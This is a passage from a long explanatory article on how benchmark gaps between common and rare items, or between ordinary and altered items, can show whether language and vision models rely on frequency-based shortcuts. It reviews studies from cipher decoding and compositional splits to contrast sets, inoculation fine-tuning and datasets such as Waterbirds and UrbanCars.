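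GPT-4's mistakes fit this account. It decoded a sentence about "Copyright Users" as one about "Prophetic Users". With a shift of 12, it decoded a sentence about something not planned from the beginning as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." That answer is fluent and its first word is almost right, but the rest has little to do with the message.

McCoy and colleagues also varied the probability of the input instead of the output. When GPT-4 encoded sentences with a shift of 13, it scored 21% on high-probability sentences and 11% on low-probability ones. They expected input probability to have a smaller effect than output probability, because an unusual input should matter only if the model needs training on those particular words, whereas an unusual output matters whenever the model's answer is uncertain.

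GPT-4 also did better on common versions of other tasks. It scored 42% on the usual form of Pig Latin, a word game that moves the start of each word to the end, and 23% on a rare form. It correctly multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but when asked to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, it answered 457.6 instead of 490.2.

The researchers chose tasks they expected to cause errors, since term frequency can't affect accuracy if a model gets everything right. The size of these effects is therefore a poor guide to their size in ordinary use.

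### The same tests on a model trained to reason

In September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained to work through a problem in writing before answering. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on o1 in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?*

On five pairs of tasks, o1 scored about the same on the common and rare versions. For example, it made acronyms from the first letters of words with 100% accuracy and from the second letters with 99.9%. Such high scores could hide a difference between the versions, so the researchers made two of the tasks harder.

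When the sorting lists were changed so that every word began with "i", o1 did substantially better at alphabetical order than at reverse alphabetical order. On ciphers, o1 scored similarly with shifts of 12 and 13 when the sentences were ordinary, but it did better with 13, the common shift, when the sentences were improbable.

Both pairs are less well matched than shifts of 1, 2 and 3. Reverse order may require an extra step. A shift of 13 is also the only shift where a model that goes in the wrong direction still gets the right answer, because the alphabet has 26 letters and moving 13 places forward or backward gives the same result.

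The effect of output probability was clearer. On the cipher task, o1's accuracy ranged from 47% for the least probable sentences to 92% for the most probable. The model also did better on more probable outputs in the other three tasks used for this comparison.

OpenAI reports how many tokens o1 uses while working on a problem, so difficulty can be measured by token count as well as accuracy. The model used far more tokens on the rare versions of the cipher and acronym tasks than on the common ones, although its accuracy was nearly identical. For the other three pairs, the rare version took about as many tokens as the common one. Token counts could also be useful for testing newer models, since a model that gets every answer right has no accuracy gap between common and rare cases but may still use more tokens on the rare ones.

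McCoy and colleagues suggest two reasons why reasoning did not remove the effect. The model may drift towards ordinary text while writing out its steps, or it may favour a line of reasoning because its answer looks more plausible. They could not check either one because OpenAI does not show users o1's full reasoning.

### Familiar parts in new combinations

Rare terms cause a problem for all these tests because a model has had less training on them. An alternative is to keep the frequency of the individual parts the same and change only how they combine. *Measuring Compositional Generalization* (Keysers, Schärli and colleagues, 2019) does this with Compositional Freebase Questions (CFQ), a set of 239,357 computer-generated questions, mostly about films, people and companies. The model must translate each question into a database query.

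They call the parts atoms and the combinations compounds. Suppose the training set contains "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?" A good test question would be "Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger?" All its parts appear in the training set, but not in this combination.

To measure how far two sets differ, they use the Chernoff coefficient. If item k makes up a share pₖ of the training set and qₖ of the test set, the divergence is

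D = 1 − Σ pₖ^α qₖ^(1−α).

The divergence is 0 when the two sets have identical shares and 1 when they have nothing in common. Keysers and colleagues use α = 0.5 for atoms, which treats the training and test sets alike, and α = 0.1 for compounds.

A small invented example shows why the second value is so low. Suppose there are only four kinds of question:

| Kind of question | Share of training set | Share of test set |
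|---|---|---|
| Who directed ...? | 45% | 5% |
| Did ... produce ...? | 45% | 5% |
| Who produced ...? | 5% | 45% |
| Did ... direct ...? | 5% | 45% |

Half the questions in each set begin with "who" and half use the verb "direct", so the atom divergence is 0. The compound divergence is

1 − 2(0.45^0.1 × 0.05^0.9) − 2(0.05^0.1 × 0.45^0.9) ≈ 0.15.

With α = 0.5, the compound divergence would be 0.40. If we remove the last two kinds from the training set, so that each of the first two makes up half of it, the atom divergence is still 0, but the compound divergence rises from 0.15 to 0.87. The low value of α makes the measure depend mostly on whether a combination occurs in training at all, and much less on how often.

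In CFQ, the atoms are the 443 rules that generated the questions, and the compounds are combinations of those rules. As in VQA-CP, a greedy algorithm builds the training and test sets. It adds one question at a time, picking the one that keeps both divergences closest to their targets. For the hardest splits, Keysers and colleagues capped atom divergence at 0.02 and made compound divergence as large as possible, which was about 0.7.

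The researchers trained three neural networks from scratch on about 96,000 questions. They did the same with SCAN, an older and simpler dataset in which the model must convert a command such as "turn left twice and jump" into a sequence of actions.

| Network | CFQ, random split | CFQ, hardest splits | SCAN, random split | SCAN, hardest splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM with attention | 97.4% | 14.9% | 99.9% | 6.1% |
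| Transformer | 98.5% | 17.9% | 100.0% | 1.1% |
| Universal Transformer | 98.0% | 18.9% | 99.9% | 1.2% |

These drops are much larger than most of the drops from common to rare terms, even though the networks had seen all the parts about equally often. On additional splits with intermediate compound divergence, accuracy fell steadily as divergence rose. Divergence explained 81% to 88% of the variation in accuracy on CFQ.

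In the hardest splits, though, length changes along with the combinations, and the test questions and queries are longer on average than the training ones. When the networks made a mistake, their output was usually too short, often because they had left out a clause, which is consistent with length being part of the problem. But length is unlikely to be the main cause, because the ratio of training to test lengths explained only 11% to 22% of the variation in accuracy.

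Two splits with the same divergence can differ a lot in difficulty. The networks scored between 29% and 37% on the first of the three hardest CFQ splits, but each averaged below 20% over all three, so they must have done far worse on the other two. A result from a single split could therefore be misleading.

The drop shows that the networks had not learned rules they could recombine freely, but it doesn't show which patterns they used instead. COGS, a dataset from 2020, uses a more specific split that tests known words in new grammatical roles. For example, a noun might appear only as a subject in training and as an object in the test. Both designs work best when researchers control all the training data, since a pretrained model's data may already include those words in the held-out roles.

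### Logic problems with implausible content

The choice of terms should not affect the answer to a logic problem. If all cats are reptiles and Tom is a cat, then Tom is a reptile, whatever one knows about cats. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training* (Gui and Ji, 2025) compares three versions of such problems: one with plausible content, one with content changed or swapped to make it implausible, and one with random strings such as "xvua" in place of the meaningful terms.

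They used PrOntoQA, which tests logical deduction, and CLadder, which tests formal reasoning about cause and effect. Both ask yes/no questions.

| Test and model | Plausible | Implausible | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| PrOntoQA, GPT-4o-mini | 83.5% | 61.25% | 78.0% |
| PrOntoQA, GPT-4o-mini with written reasoning | 87.0% | 74.0% | 80.05% |
| PrOntoQA, GPT-4o | 85.0% | 67.0% | 78.25% |
| PrOntoQA, GPT-4o with written reasoning | 86.5% | 80.25% | 80.5% |
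| CLadder, GPT-4o | 55.58% | 55.67% | 55.76% |
| CLadder, GPT-4o with written reasoning | 70.0% | 71.15% | 72.36% |

The random strings have no familiar associations that could help or mislead, so they can be used to split GPT-4o's 18-point drop on PrOntoQA into two parts. Accuracy fell by about 7 points when random strings replaced plausible terms, and was another 11 points lower when the content was misleading. With written reasoning, the second part almost disappeared. The remaining 6 points could come from the loss of helpful associations or from the difficulty of keeping track of strange names.

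Written reasoning helped less when the prompt also included solved examples. GPT-4o's accuracy on implausible problems was 73.5% with the examples and 80.25% without them. Gui and Ji think the examples introduced misleading associations of their own.

On CLadder, by contrast, GPT-4o's accuracy without written reasoning was the same on plausible and implausible problems, but it was close to the 50% expected from guessing, so it had little room to drop. With written reasoning, accuracy was 70% on plausible problems and about a point higher on implausible ones. This result is more informative because accuracy had much more room to fall. Gui and Ji attribute the lack of a drop to CLadder's complex and formal questions, which offer fewer surface clues.

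Fine-tuning on plausible problems made the shortcut stronger. Gui and Ji trained Qwen2.5-3B, a model with about 3 billion parameters, to give only the answer, using 90% of the PrOntoQA data. It then scored 100% on plausible problems and 58% on implausible ones. When they replaced the meaningful terms with random capital letters before training, it scored 99.25% on the plausible problems and 91.5% on the implausible ones. They made the same replacement in the test problems, so the model saw no implausible content. Replacing the terms is therefore a way to avoid the shortcut, but the experiment doesn't show that the model learned to resist it.

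Nobody counted how often the statements in these problems occur in training data. A false statement such as "cats are reptiles" is probably rare, but it also contradicts what the model has learned about cats. Either the rarity or the contradiction could cause the drop on PrOntoQA. GPT-4o's better results with random strings, which are even rarer, suggest the contradiction matters more.

### Comparing the words in a corpus with those in a benchmark

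Frequency can also affect scores on a whole benchmark. Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, asked whether models do better on benchmarks whose words are common in their training data. Let Q(w) be the share of a benchmark's words that are word w, and P(w) the share in the training data. Their measure, unigram cross-entropy, is

UCE = −Σ Q(w) log₂ P(w).

A lower value means a better match. If a corpus used every word in the benchmark half as often, the value would rise by one bit.

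The researchers trained models with up to 3.36 billion parameters from scratch on different web collections, using the same training method. For the largest models, they compared three collections on eight benchmarks, including both sets of ARC questions. On all eight, models trained on collections with lower UCE were more accurate. One of the three collections, C4, has a reputation for lower quality than the other two, but models trained on it did better on some benchmarks, which were the ones its words matched better.

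The collections differ in many ways besides their word counts, so the researchers also varied the match within each collection. They ranked documents by how much each improved the match to seven benchmarks, kept between 20% and 100% of them, and trained a model on the same amount of text each time. In DCLM, one of the collections, accuracy on the seven benchmarks rose by about 14 percentage points for each one-bit drop in UCE. Accuracy on four other benchmarks showed no such trend.

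Copies of test questions in the selected documents explain little of the gain. When the researchers removed documents that shared a run of 13 words with a benchmark, selected again and retrained, 3.40 points of the 4.13-point gain remained. But documents with similar words tend to cover similar topics in a similar style. A model trained on them may learn more of the relevant facts, so the gain need not come from word frequency itself.

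UCE, the measure of vocabulary match that predicted scores on science and common-sense questions, did not predict which collections would do best on MathQA (arithmetic), BLiMP (grammar) or a test in languages other than English. The MathQA result does not contradict Razeghi and colleagues, because they counted the particular numbers in each question, while UCE summarises all the words in a benchmark.

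The researchers scored most benchmarks by checking which answer text the model assigned the highest probability. Word frequency probably matters more under this method than it would for a model that reasons before answering. They did not test whether the effect persists after the training that turns a base model into an assistant. Kim and colleagues also cite *Lexical Popularity* (Ruzzetti, Zanzotto and Caselli, 2026) for a correlation between performance and the popularity of the words in individual test items.

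### Metaphors that did not depend on frequency

Kurtyigit, Schulte im Walde and Fraser (2026), in *Learning the Cue or Learning the Word?*, found no link between pretraining frequency and RoBERTa's scores on a metaphor task. RoBERTa had to decide whether a verb is metaphorical in its sentence, as "absorbed" is in "The committee absorbed the cost".

In one study, researchers removed 30 verbs from the fine-tuning data and then tested the model on 20 sentences with each. For comparison, they also tested it on new sentences with 30 verbs that remained in the data. The model's F1 score was 0.817 on the verbs seen in fine-tuning and 0.672 on the held-out ones, compared with about 0.5 for guessing. Performance on the held-out verbs did not correlate with how common they were in pretraining.

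To find out what the model was using, the researchers hid the verb in each sentence. The score on held-out verbs stayed about the same, which suggests that the model had been relying on the context. The score on verbs the model had seen in fine-tuning fell to about the same level. This is evidence that the two sets were similarly difficult, and that the original difference came mostly from that exposure.

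The lack of a correlation is weaker evidence. With only 30 verbs, a correlation would have to be above about 0.36 to be distinguishable from chance, and scores based on 20 sentences per verb are imprecise. The held-out verbs include "go", "make", "look" and "put", and even the less common ones, such as "regard" and "collect", are everyday words, so RoBERTa must have seen all of them many times in pretraining. The result therefore makes a strong frequency effect among familiar verbs unlikely, but it doesn't show how the model would do on a verb it had hardly ever seen.

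## Does the drop between splits measure reliance on a shortcut?

A drop between splits does not by itself measure reliance on a shortcut, because harder questions, wrong labels, unfamiliar material or different answer options can also cause one. Researchers can check for each of these, but every check leaves some uncertainty.

### What else can lower the score on hard items?

Wrong labels can produce a drop between splits even for a perfect model. If 2% of the easy items and 10% of the hard ones have wrong labels, a model that always gives the true answer scores 8 points lower on the hard items. RePOPE found label problems of this kind in POPE. The risk is greater when designers choose items because models fail on them, since a wrong label makes a correct answer look like a failure.

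*Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) measured this with ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, which annotators have since relabelled. The original label was wrong for 11.1% of all images, but for 61% of the roughly 1,900 that all 66 classifiers in the main comparison got wrong. Another 26% of those 1,900 had a correct label but showed several labelled objects. Only 11% were correctly labelled images of a single kind of object, which is what a designer would want. Human review can prevent much of this. ImageNet-A was also built from model failures, but people picked out the clear images, and about 10% of its labels are wrong, which is no higher than ImageNet's rate.

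The number of answer options can also affect the drop between splits. A model that knows half the answers and guesses the rest scores 75% with two options but 62.5% with four, a 12.5-point gap with no difference in knowledge. The options also affect which items seem hard. Guo replayed ImageNet-A's selection rule, under which models choose among only 200 of the 1,000 classes. Of the images the rule selected, 24.1% had wrong labels, compared with the 60.4% predicted by the trend from tests with all 1,000 classes.

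Hard items may also contain something that was rare in the model's training data. HANS, a 2019 test set for natural language inference, targets the shortcut of answering "entailment" whenever the hypothesis repeats the words of the premise. For example, "The doctors visited the lawyer" does not entail "The lawyer visited the doctors", although the words are the same. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) compared HANS with ordinary MultiNLI items in which over 80% of the hypothesis words also appear in the premise.

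| Test items | Model | Gap in points | Accuracy when the answer is "entailment" | Accuracy when it is not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HANS | BERT-base | 86.3 | 99.2% | 12.9% |
| HANS | RoBERTa-large | 43.7 | 99.9% | 56.2% |
| MultiNLI, high overlap | BERT-base | 13.9 | 96.4% | 82.5% |
| MultiNLI, high overlap | RoBERTa-large | 3.5 | 97.1% | 93.6% |

RoBERTa-large's gap is 12 times as large on HANS as on MultiNLI, even though the model and the shortcut are the same. Joshi and colleagues point out that HANS requires understanding constructions that are rare in MultiNLI, such as the passive in "The senators were helped by the managers". The smaller gap may not measure reliance accurately either, because ordinary MultiNLI items may contain other clues, such as "not", that help a model avoid the mistake.

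Tests that use altered pictures have the same problem. *When Words Speak Louder than Images* warns that they assume models can interpret altered pictures as well as ordinary ones, which nobody has verified.

The main checks rule out different explanations:

| Check | What it helps rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Matched items | Differences in the matched property, such as the reasoning required | Differences that nobody matched |
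| Minimal edits | Most differences between the easy and hard item | Whether the edit adds something unfamiliar or a new clue |
| Direction of errors | Random mistakes | Whether the model fell back on the shortcut because it lacked information |
| Difficulty estimates | Items that are harder for everyone | Items that are harder only for models |
| Brief fine-tuning on hard items | A skill that the model cannot quickly learn | Whether it learned the skill or another shortcut |

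CommonWhy is an example of the first, since it applies the same rules to popular and obscure entities.

### Equal gaps with different errors

Suppose two models each score 90% on the easy items and 60% on the hard ones. Each question has four options, and on the hard items one of the wrong options is the shortcut's answer. Out of 100 hard items, each model gets 40 wrong. Model A gives the shortcut's answer 36 times and Model B gives it 10 times. If the 40 errors were split evenly among the three wrong options, about 13 would be the shortcut's answer. Both models' scores drop by 30 points, but only Model A's errors suggest that it used the shortcut.

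Errors are rarely spread so evenly. The shortcut's answer may be the most plausible wrong option even to someone who has never seen the training data, so a count slightly above 13 would be weak evidence of reliance on the shortcut.

For *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) made 554 pairs of pictures, one ordinary and one with an unusual number of some part, such as a rabbit with four ears. They asked 16 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, to count the parts. Average accuracy fell from 91.6% on the ordinary pictures to 49.5% on the altered ones. On the altered pictures, the models gave the usual count 39.1% of the time and another wrong count 11.4% of the time, so 77% of the errors matched the shortcut's answer. Results were similar when the models had to write the number themselves instead of choosing from answer options, so the options do not explain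 the pattern.

Alzahrani and colleagues argue that poor counting would have spread the errors over many numbers. But people and models that miscount tend to be off by one or two, and the usual count is often that close to the right one. Models also gave the usual count much more often when the edit removed parts (64% to 67%) than when it added them (22% to 36%). The researchers suggest that a missing part is easier to overlook than an added one. If so, how often the models gave the usual count also depended on how well they detected the edit.

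A stronger test is to disrupt the shortcut and see whether the answers change. Alzahrani and colleagues blurred everything except the parts to be counted, which made the animal or object harder to recognise. Accuracy on the altered pictures rose by 4.3 points, and the share of answers giving the usual count fell by 4.8 points.

Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) found a larger effect in an earlier test, reported in *Vision Language Models are Biased*. They showed five models altered versions of familiar things, such as an Adidas logo with four stripes, and removed the background from some images.

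| Answer | With background | Without background |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 17.05% | 38.14% |
| Familiar answer | 75.70% | 35.12% |
| Other wrong answer | 7.25% | 26.74% |

The share of familiar answers fell by about 41 points, but only about half of those answers were replaced by right ones, and the rest by other mistakes. In many cases, then, the models still could not count the parts correctly when they stopped giving the familiar answer. A model may use a shortcut to make up for a skill it lacks, as the results of the perfect-vision model on GQA-OOD also suggested.

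On yes/no questions, knowing which wrong answer a model gave adds no information beyond its score, because there is only one wrong answer. Vo and colleagues also asked questions such as "Is this an animal with 4 legs?" The models scored 100% on the original pictures, where the answer was "yes", and 25.11% on the altered ones, where it was "no". A score so far below 50% rules out random guessing, but a general tendency to say "yes" would produce the same pattern as reliance on a shortcut.

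Follow-up questions can test whether the model had the information it needed. In one example from *When Words Speak Louder than Images*, women are playing soccer on a beach while men play volleyball, and the model has to complete the caption "Some women are playing __ on the beach." Without the picture, it is likely to choose "volleyball". The researchers asked follow-up questions in cases like this where four models kept their wrong text-based answer after seeing the picture. The models were right 64% to 93% of the time on questions such as whether soccer was being played, but only 16% to 30% of the time on questions such as whether the women were playing volleyball. They had often recognised the right activity without rejecting the one the text suggested, though a tendency to say "yes" could again explain part of the difference.

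### How much of a gap does difficulty explain?

To estimate the gap without the shortcut, we need a reference group that cannot use it. Suppose such a group scores 12 points lower on the hard items than on the easy ones. If difficulty affects the models and the reference group equally, it explains 12 points of the models' 30-point drop and leaves 18 unexplained.

"Equally" is a stronger assumption than it sounds, because the same added difficulty costs a different number of points at different levels of accuracy. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, describes this with a formula. In its simplest form, the probability that someone with ability θ correctly answers an item of difficulty b is

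P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b)).

The curve is steepest at 50% and flattens near 0% and 100%, so a group close to a perfect score loses few points when the items get harder. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, used this formula to estimate the difficulty of the items in 25 current benchmarks. If we apply it to our two models, the meaning of a 12-point drop depends on where the reference group started:

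| Reference group | Expected score for a model that starts at 90% | Unexplained part of the 30-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| 98% to 86% | 53.0% | None (expected drop is 37.0 points) |
| 90% to 78% | 78.0% | 18.0 points |
| 70% to 58% | 84.2% | 24.2 points |

The estimate of 18 points is therefore right only if the reference group started at about the same accuracy as the models.

In *CounterCount*, people scored 98.9% on the ordinary pictures and 97.5% on the altered ones. Under the formula, the same added difficulty would lower a model's score from 91.6% to about 82.5%. Difficulty could therefore explain about 9 points of the 42.1-point gap, leaving 33, even though people's scores fell by only 1.4 points. The human scores also come from majority votes among 25 people per picture, and the majority would almost always be right even if only 70% of people counted correctly. The altered pictures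 may therefore be harder for an individual than the human scores suggest.

Other models can also serve as the reference group. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) classes an item as easy for a model if more than 75% of the other models get it right, and as hard if fewer than 25% do. But difficulty rankings can depend on which models are used. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) divided eight models into two groups of four in every possible way and compared the groups' rankings. The rank correlation was between 0.68 and 0.87 on one set of problems, but only between 0.37 and 0.53 on another.

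A more serious problem is that the reference models may share the shortcut. All 16 models in *CounterCount* did worse on the altered pictures. Difficulty estimates based on those models would be high for a picture of a rabbit with four ears, although people find it easy. Adjusting for difficulty would then also remove the effect of the shortcut.

Designers can instead choose items for the easy and hard splits that have the same estimated difficulty, but errors in the estimates can themselves create a gap in scores. This happened with ImageNet-v2, a 2019 test set that repeats ImageNet's procedure with new photographs. Its designers measured how easy an image was by the share of annotators who accepted its label, and matched the new images to the old ones on this measure. Models still scored about 12 points lower on the new set.

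Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced much of this drop to the matching. Each estimate came from only about ten annotators, and the new images came from a pool with lower average quality, so a new image's high score was more likely to be due to chance. When they measured the images again with 40 annotators each, an average of 85.2% accepted the label of an old image and 80.7% that of a new one. After correcting for this bias, they estimated that only 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the 11.7-point drop remained unexplained.

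*The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) attributes a substantial part of the same drop to images with several valid labels, which are more common in the new set. The two explanations may overlap. A designer who matches rare items to common ones could create a false gap in the same way, so they should measure the chosen items again with new annotators.

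### Contrast sets

A designer can avoid most of these matching problems by changing only a small part of each item. To build a contrast set, experts make small edits to test items, usually changing the right answer. In one item from *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020), the model must judge whether it is true that two similar chow dogs are face to face in a picture. Replacing "two" with "three", or the dogs with cats, makes the statement false. A clue elsewhere in the sentence still points to the old answer, so a model that relies on it will get the original right and the edited version wrong.

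The team made contrast sets for ten language datasets and found accuracy drops of up to 25%. They also measured consistency, the share of sets in which a model gets every item right. Consistency is naturally lower than accuracy, so a drop from accuracy to consistency does not in itself indicate a shortcut. For example, a model that gets 90% of items right, with independent errors, will get every item right in only 66% of four-item sets.

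A good score doesn't rule out a shortcut either, because the shortcut may still work after the edits. *Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) examined the contrast sets for BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, and IMDb, a set of film reviews. In the BoolQ sets, the edits changed the answer 43% of the time for a typical word, and most of the links between single words and answers disappeared. In the film reviews, the edits changed the answer every time, and the links stayed about as strong as before. This makes sense because someone who turns a positive review into a negative one will replace "perfect" with a word such as "awful". A program that only counted positive and negative words could get both versions right. The paper recommends edits that change the answer about half the time.

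### Brief fine-tuning on hard items

Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, proposed another check. They train a model on the original data, train it a little more on a small number of hard items, and then test it again on both kinds. They distinguish three outcomes:

1. **The gap closes and the original score stays high.** The model could handle the hard items and had only lacked suitable examples.
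2. **Neither score changes.** The model cannot readily learn what the hard items require.
3. **The original score falls.** The hard items conflict with the original data in some way, for example because they have different answer frequencies or clues of their own.

All three outcomes occurred with models of the time. Other researchers had built two of the tests by adding a pointless phrase to the hypothesis, such as "and true is true". After extra training on 100 such examples, the inference model ESIM closed over 90% of the gap without losing much accuracy on the original items. Extra training hardly helped with misspelled words.

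The first outcome is good evidence that the gap does not come from a missing skill. It doesn't show whether the model gave up a shortcut or just got used to unfamiliar wording, since a few examples could correct either problem.

In the third outcome, a small gap can hide a shortcut. On a test of numerical reasoning, ESIM closed the gap after fine-tuning on 100 examples but lost accuracy on the original data. It probably didn't learn arithmetic from so few examples. Liu and colleagues found that three simple rules could score over 80% on that test. For example, 35% of the hypotheses contained "more than" or "less than", and 95% of these were labelled "neutral". A model that had learned such rules would do well on the hard items without understanding the numbers. A shortcut can also help a model on hard items without fine-tuning, as when names give away nationality on PopQA.

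Later work has found similar side effects. *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) fine-tuned a model on 100 to 300 altered items about tables. Accuracy improved on difficult altered items but fell on the original tests.

### Models that standard scores do not separate

Even with these problems, a hard split can reveal large differences between models that score similarly on an ordinary test. In *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*, Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar (2022) trained each model on MultiNLI six times and reported its median result on the word-overlap part of HANS.

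| Model | Passes through the training data | Ordinary test | Overlap gives the right answer | Overlap gives the wrong answer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base | 1 | 85.9% | 99.4% | 9.7% | 89.7 |
| RoBERTa-large | 1 | 87.8% | 99.8% | 81.4% | 18.4 |
| RoBERTa-base | 6 | 87.1% | 98.0% | 76.8% | 21.2 |
| BERT-base | 1 | 83.8% | 97.3% | 3.6% | 93.7 |
| BERT-base | 6 | 84.5% | 62.0% | 43.5% | 18.5 |

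After one pass, the two RoBERTa models differ by 1.9 points on the ordinary test but by 71.7 points on the HANS items where word overlap is misleading. RoBERTa-base scores 9.7% on those items, far below the 50% expected from guessing between two answers, because it almost always answers "entailment". Unfamiliar sentences alone would not push accuracy so low.

The gap by itself would be misleading here too. RoBERTa-large after one pass and BERT-base after six have almost the same gap, but RoBERTa-large is accurate on both kinds of item and BERT-base is close to guessing. Much of the improvement in BERT-base's gap came from a 35-point loss on the easier items. A program that ignored the sentences and answered "entailment" 60% of the time would have a gap of 20 points, because it would score 60% on the items where that answer is correct and 40% on the others.

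Bandel and colleagues conclude that larger models and longer training reduce reliance on word overlap. The improvement was much smaller on a test of paraphrases, where the larger RoBERTa scored only 19.0% on the misleading items after one training pass. Song and colleagues report that when models learn from examples in the prompt, larger ones are often more prone to shortcuts. One explanation they discuss is that larger models learn more from those examples, including any misleading patterns. Both findings can be right, because long training on varied data includes cases where the shortcut fails, while a handful of examples in a prompt may not. In *CounterCount*, larger models did better in most families but worse in one.

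### Should every clue count as a shortcut?

Researchers also disagree about which patterns a model should avoid using. Gardner and colleagues take the strictest position in *Competency Problems*, arguing that in a test of language understanding, no single word should give any information about the answer. If there are two labels, each should be correct half the time whenever a given word is present. "Amazing" appears mostly in positive film reviews, but a competent reader knows that it can also be negated or sarcastic. Using the word as a clue is sensible for sorting reviews, but they count the correlation as spurious when the goal is to test understanding.

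They look for such links with a statistical test. If a word appears n times, a share p̂ of its items have a certain label, and p₀ is the share expected by chance, then

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n).

SNLI has three labels, so p₀ is 1/3. Suppose 40% of the items with a certain word are contradictions. If the word appears 100 times, z is 1.4, which could easily be chance. If it appears 10,000 times, z is 14.1, far above the threshold of about 5 for testing 28,000 words at once. PMI is the same in both cases. The test therefore flags common words with slight links to a label, such as "for" and "to" with neutral. It also flags more of them as a dataset grows, even if the writers' habits stay the same.

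Models pick up these links. The researchers gave single words, one at a time, as input to a model trained on SNLI. On average, the model assigned the linked label 8 to 15 percentage points more probability for the words with the strongest links than for those with the weakest. One-word inputs are very unnatural, as the researchers acknowledge, so the effect may differ in real sentences.

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects that this definition groups together two kinds of link. Suppose reviewers like pizza and dislike sushi, so that "pizza" predicts a positive review. Changing the dish in "the pizza was amazing" leaves the sentiment the same, and another group of reviewers may prefer sushi. "Amazing" also predicts a positive review, but replacing it with "greasy" changes the sentiment. Designers should worry about the first kind of link, because it can disappear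 with a new group of reviewers. The second would disappear only if the word changed its meaning or writers started negating it much more often.

A word can also affect the label without being correlated with it. If writers used "is delicious" and "isn't delicious" equally often, and did the same with "disappointing", none of these words would predict the sentiment on its own, but changing one of them would still reverse it. Eisenstein concludes that identifying a harmful shortcut from counts requires knowledge of the task.

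Joshi and colleagues make a similar distinction with two probabilities:

- **Necessity:** among items that contain the word and have a certain label, how often the label would change if another suitable word replaced it.
- **Sufficiency:** among items that lack the word and have a different label, how often adding the word would produce that label.

The name "Spielberg" in a film review is neither necessary nor sufficient for a positive label. "Not" is often necessary for a contradiction, as in "The differential will not grow", but not sufficient. Joshi and colleagues define a word as spurious if it is not fully sufficient, and they admit that this definition may cover nearly every word, much as in *Competency Problems*. But they expect a good model to ignore "Spielberg" and to use "not" together with the rest of the sentence.

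The two kinds of word need different tests. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) distinguishes invariance tests, where an edit should leave the prediction unchanged, from sensitivity tests, where it should change the prediction. A designer can replace "Spielberg" with another director and check that the prediction stays the same. Replacing "not" should often change the prediction, so a change doesn't indicate a shortcut. The designer instead has to keep "not" and change the words around it until the right answer is different. The new wording may be unfamiliar to the model, as the passives in HANS were.

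## What does changing the training data show?

Suppose researchers train one copy of a model on photographs in which 80% of the roses are red and another on photographs in which four colours each make up 25%, then test both copies on the same roses. If the blue roses are blurred, both copies are tested on the same blurred images, so blur alone cannot explain why the first copy calls more of them red. A correlation between accuracy and corpus counts cannot rule out such explanations. For example, the numbers that GPT-J multiplied best were small or round as well as common, so they may have been easier to multiply for reasons other than frequency.

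Changing the training data supports a causal claim about the change as a whole, which may have several parts. When Kandpal and colleagues deleted documents, they removed facts along with pairs of names. When Kervadec and colleagues trained a model on questions with more unevenly distributed answers, the training data also contained fewer examples of the rare answers. Researchers have more control if they add the pattern to the data themselves.

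### Birds and cars on pasted backgrounds

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds were on water and 95% of the landbirds were on land. In the test set, both kinds of bird were split evenly between the two backgrounds. A standard image classifier scored 97.3% when the researchers weighted the test results to match the training mix, but only 60.0% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background.

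Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land, so a shortage of examples may have contributed to the drop. The researchers used the same training and test images with group DRO, a training method that concentrates on whichever combination has the highest error. When they also limited overfitting, the model reached 84.6% accuracy on its worst combination, so the test images themselves were not the main obstacle.

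Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, built two patterns into a dataset called UrbanCars. Each picture shows a car on a pasted background with another object beside it, and the model has to tell city cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. In training, 95% of city cars have a city background, such as an alley, and 95% have a city object, such as a fire hydrant. The same percentages of country cars have a country background, such as a forest road, and a country object, such as a cow. In the test, neither the background nor the object predicts the type of car.

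| Training data | Accuracy at the training mix | Drop when the background misleads | Drop when the object misleads | Drop when both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.6% | 15.3 points | 11.2 points | 69.2 points |
| Balanced for background | 92.6% | none | 36.4 points | 35.8 points |
| Balanced for object | 93.1% | 60.2 points | none | 62.4 points |

With the original data, the two separate drops add up to 26.5 points, but the drop when both cues mislead is 69.2 points. If only the background misleads, the object still indicates the right answer. A test that breaks one pattern at a time can therefore greatly understate how much a model relies on each pattern.

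Removing one shortcut also strengthened the other. Balancing the backgrounds more than tripled the drop for misleading objects, from 11.2 to 36.4 points. Part of that increase may come from having less data, because balancing discarded about 90% of the images. But the drop still rose to 26.9 points when the researchers used group DRO, which keeps every image, against the background shortcut alone. VQA-VS was designed to detect this kind of switch between shortcuts.

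### The same test items in three arrangements

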